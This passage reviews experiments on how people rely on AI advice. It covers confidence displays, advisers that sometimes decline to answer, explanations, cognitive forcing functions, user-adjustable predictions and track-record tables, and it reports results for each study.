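Users respond to these scores anyway. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI was more certain and 5.6 when it was less certain. Whether the advice was right made a smaller difference (5.8 compared with 5.7). Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

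*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a way of showing uncertainty in the advice. About 400 people answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and answered again. Some of them saw the words to which the model had assigned a low probability highlighted in red. These participants followed 38% of the wrong advice that contradicted their first answers, compared with 56% without highlighting, but they also followed less of the right advice (52% compared with 66%). Highlighting therefore widened the gap between following right and wrong advice only from 10 percentage points to 14. Participants who saw it also spent longer on the advice and found it less helpful. One likely problem is that a word's probability depends partly on how many other ways there are to phrase the same thing, so an unlikely word can appear in a correct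 answer.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments in which people were better at telling right advice from wrong after seeing how uncertain the AI was about a case or how likely it was to be correct. Confidence scores can therefore help, but only if they separate right from wrong advice on the questions where users need them.

### Declining to answer

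An adviser can also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. If the saver's adviser declined every pension question, she would decide about pensions herself without having to interpret a score. But she would also lose the correct pension recommendations. If she could only guess about pensions, she would get about 88 answers in 100 right instead of 90, so she would be better off with the mediocre advice.

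An AI that sometimes declines to advise may also change how people treat the advice it does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group received AI advice every time. The other group read that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial, and saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

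| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who rated their financial skill highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

People who rated themselves as experts accepted more advice from an AI that sometimes declined to give advice. Everyone else accepted less, but that drop could be due to chance. How skilled people thought they were predicted their response, but their actual accuracy did not.

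Constant advice seems to have tired the experts. When their first answers were wrong, experts who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among those whose AI sometimes declined to advise, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of weighing each recommendation, which experts rated at 2.6 out of 5 when the AI always advised and 2.1 when it sometimes declined. But they estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the 15-point difference has some other cause.

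The experiment can't show whether abstention helps experts tell good advice from bad, because the advice was never wrong. Experts who became more receptive to good advice might have become more receptive to bad advice too. A real system that declined when it was likely to be wrong would give less bad advice, but in this experiment the researchers chose at random when the AI would decline.

### Explanations and transparent models

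An explanation should help users tell good advice from bad when it is easier to check than the advice itself. If the adviser recommends plan B to a saver because it charges no exit fee, she can look up the fee. If it says that plan B suits her "risk profile", she has learned nothing that would reveal a mistake.

Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each participant judged 16 cars after seeing photographs, specifications and a verdict from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw a written explanation. Some saw two further AI verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications.

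| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 64% | 67% |

Explanations significantly improved people's accuracy, but the researchers found no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. People mostly followed the AI more often. This raised their accuracy because the AI was right 75% of the time, and always following it would have raised their accuracy further. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, the same explanations could have lowered accuracy.

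Showing people the separate verdicts made almost no difference when the verdicts disagreed. When they agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice people followed from 71% to 80%, but also raised the share of wrong advice they followed from about 63% to 75%. Agreement was no reason to trust the advice more, because the researchers had picked the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its verdicts agreed or not. All the verdicts also came from the same model, which could have made the same mistake twice.

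Gor and colleagues found that explanations citing specific clues in the question helped quiz players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players trusted explanations for features such as quotations, while different features, such as coherent reasoning, predicted a right answer.

Designers can also use a model simple enough for people to see how it works, instead of explaining single answers. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a model that predicted hourly bike rentals by adding up separate contributions from the weather, the time of day and other factors. All 280 participants learned that its predictions were off by 80 bikes on average, and about half also saw graphs of how each factor affected the prediction. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who saw the graphs chose it,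 compared with 60% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who saw the graphs made slightly smaller errors (109 bikes compared with 116), but this difference wasn't significant either ($p = 0.09$). Those who had to choose made one choice for all 20 predictions, so their choices couldn't show whether the graphs helped them spot the bad ones.

### Thinking before following the advice

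Users may miss errors because they accept an answer before thinking about the question. Designers can interrupt this habit with *cognitive forcing functions*, which make people stop and reason. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

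In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three alternatives to showing an AI's suggestion immediately. They asked 199 people to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

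When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people in the three forcing conditions followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% of the time for people who saw the suggestion immediately. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the immediate group. But people with no AI found it in 49% of the same meals, so the AI's errors still did a lot of harm. The three forcing conditions did not differ significantly, so there is no reason here to prefer a 30-second wait to a button.

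Over all the meals, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time when they were forced to think and 56% when they were not. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these figures roughly imply that people's accuracy when it was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice would then have grown from about 8 points to 19, which suggests that they could better tell right advice from wrong. Overall accuracy barely rose because people lost a little on the many meals where the AI was right and gained a lot on the few where it was wrong.

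Thinking first also made the system seem more complex, and people who enjoy hard thinking seemed to benefit most. Participants who trusted the AI more followed more of its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, but not significantly more of its right ones, which is another reason not to judge remedies by how much people trust the AI.

The later experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested two other prompts. One was a standard disclaimer that reminded people to verify the advice. The other left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the model's reasoning. Participants answered the law school questions and also estimated the number of beans in a jar. For the jar, "followed" in the table means they moved their estimate more than halfway to the AI's.

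| Form of the advice | Law questions: followed right advice | Law questions: followed wrong advice | Jar: followed helpful advice | Jar: followed unhelpful advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

The disclaimer raised the gap on the law questions from 10 points to 27 and added almost no time. This is surprising because the disclaimer was the same sentence whether the advice was right or wrong, and the result may not hold up. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the 17-point improvement is about 21 points either way, and the disclaimer made little difference to the gap for the jar. People may also learn to ignore a warning they see every time.

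Prompting people to think is of little use if it makes good advice too much trouble to follow. Leaving out the answer seemed to help with the law questions but removed the gap entirely for the jar, where people had to do a calculation to find out what the AI recommended and many apparently didn't bother. It also nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first estimate.

### Letting users adjust the answer

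Some people reject an algorithm because they cannot change its answer. In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its predictions slightly, and that they made better predictions as a result.

Bohlen and colleagues found the same with bike rentals. When participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 51% chose the model. When they could change each prediction by up to 50 bikes, 74% chose it. A third group always saw the model's predictions and could change them freely.

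| What participants could do | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Use the model unchanged, or predict alone | 128 bikes |
| Change the model's predictions by up to 50, or predict alone | 110 bikes |
| Change the model's predictions freely | 100 bikes |

The benefit came from getting people to use the model, not from their corrections. The model's own predictions were off by about 80 bikes, so people who could change them freely made them worse on average. But if those who used the model unchanged were off by 80, those who refused it must have been off by nearly 180. Giving users some control therefore added much less error than having them refuse the model.

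Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had access to its predictions. A researcher could test whether this was skill or luck by checking whether people made larger changes to predictions that were further from the truth. The same check would show whether control over the output helps people tell good predictions from bad ones or only makes them more willing to accept the model.

### What a track record should show

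None of these remedies replaces a good record, which tells users how much to rely on the adviser before they consider a particular case. For the saver, a useful display might look like this:

| Version 3, January to June 2026 | Adviser right | Your first answers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Savings plans | 157 of 160 | 28 of 40 |
| Pensions | 23 of 40 | 7 of 10 |

A useful track record separates the types of question, shows the number of cases, their dates and the version of the adviser they came from, and compares the adviser with the user. Researchers have tested some of these features more than others.

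The best direct test of telling users how an AI's accuracy varies by type of case is in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera et al., 2023). The 225 participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Everyone with AI help read that the AI was 90% accurate. Some also saw a note whenever a case belonged to a type that the AI handled badly, such as hotel reviews with more than three exclamation marks, where it was right only 20% of the time.

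People who saw the notes did significantly better on the reviews and the birds than people without an AI, but not significantly better overall than people who had the same AI without the notes. The notes helped most clearly with two similar woodpeckers, which the AI identified correctly only 20% of the time. The AI misled people who hadn't been warned, and those who saw the notes did significantly better. On the reviews, the notes produced no detectable improvement in the cases they described, although reversing the AI's advice on reviews full of exclamation marks would have given the right answer 80% of the time. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. People also saw the notes while they were deciding, so a table on a separate page might help less.

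People can also learn an adviser's weak subjects by watching it. In the quiz tournaments, teams could stop an AI teammate from answering on its own, and they did so up to 30% more often on subjects that were hard for it, such as music. These decisions earned 79% of the extra points possible with perfect foresight, but 73% of the decisions came later than they should have. A record sorted by subject might have let teams act sooner, though the tournaments didn't test one.

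Some evidence supports comparing the adviser with the user. Participants in the speed-dating experiments seemed to trust a model more when they saw that it had outscored them. Mishra and colleagues also cite a successful 2023 experiment by Ma and colleagues, which used estimates of how likely the person and the AI each were to be right. A count of past disagreements, showing how often the adviser was right, would be more direct still, because the saver has to choose only when the two disagree.

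The proposal to display the number of cases, the date and the version still rests on arithmetic about how records mislead, not on tests of displays. In the saver's table, she scores 70% on pensions and the adviser scores 58%, but she has answered only ten pension questions. If she starts with no opinion of either, there is about a one in four chance that the adviser is really better. A display that showed only the percentages would hide this uncertainty. Researchers could test whether users take the number of cases into account by showing some people "70% of 10 cases" and others "70% of 1,000 cases", then comparing how much each group revises its opinion after the same few errors.
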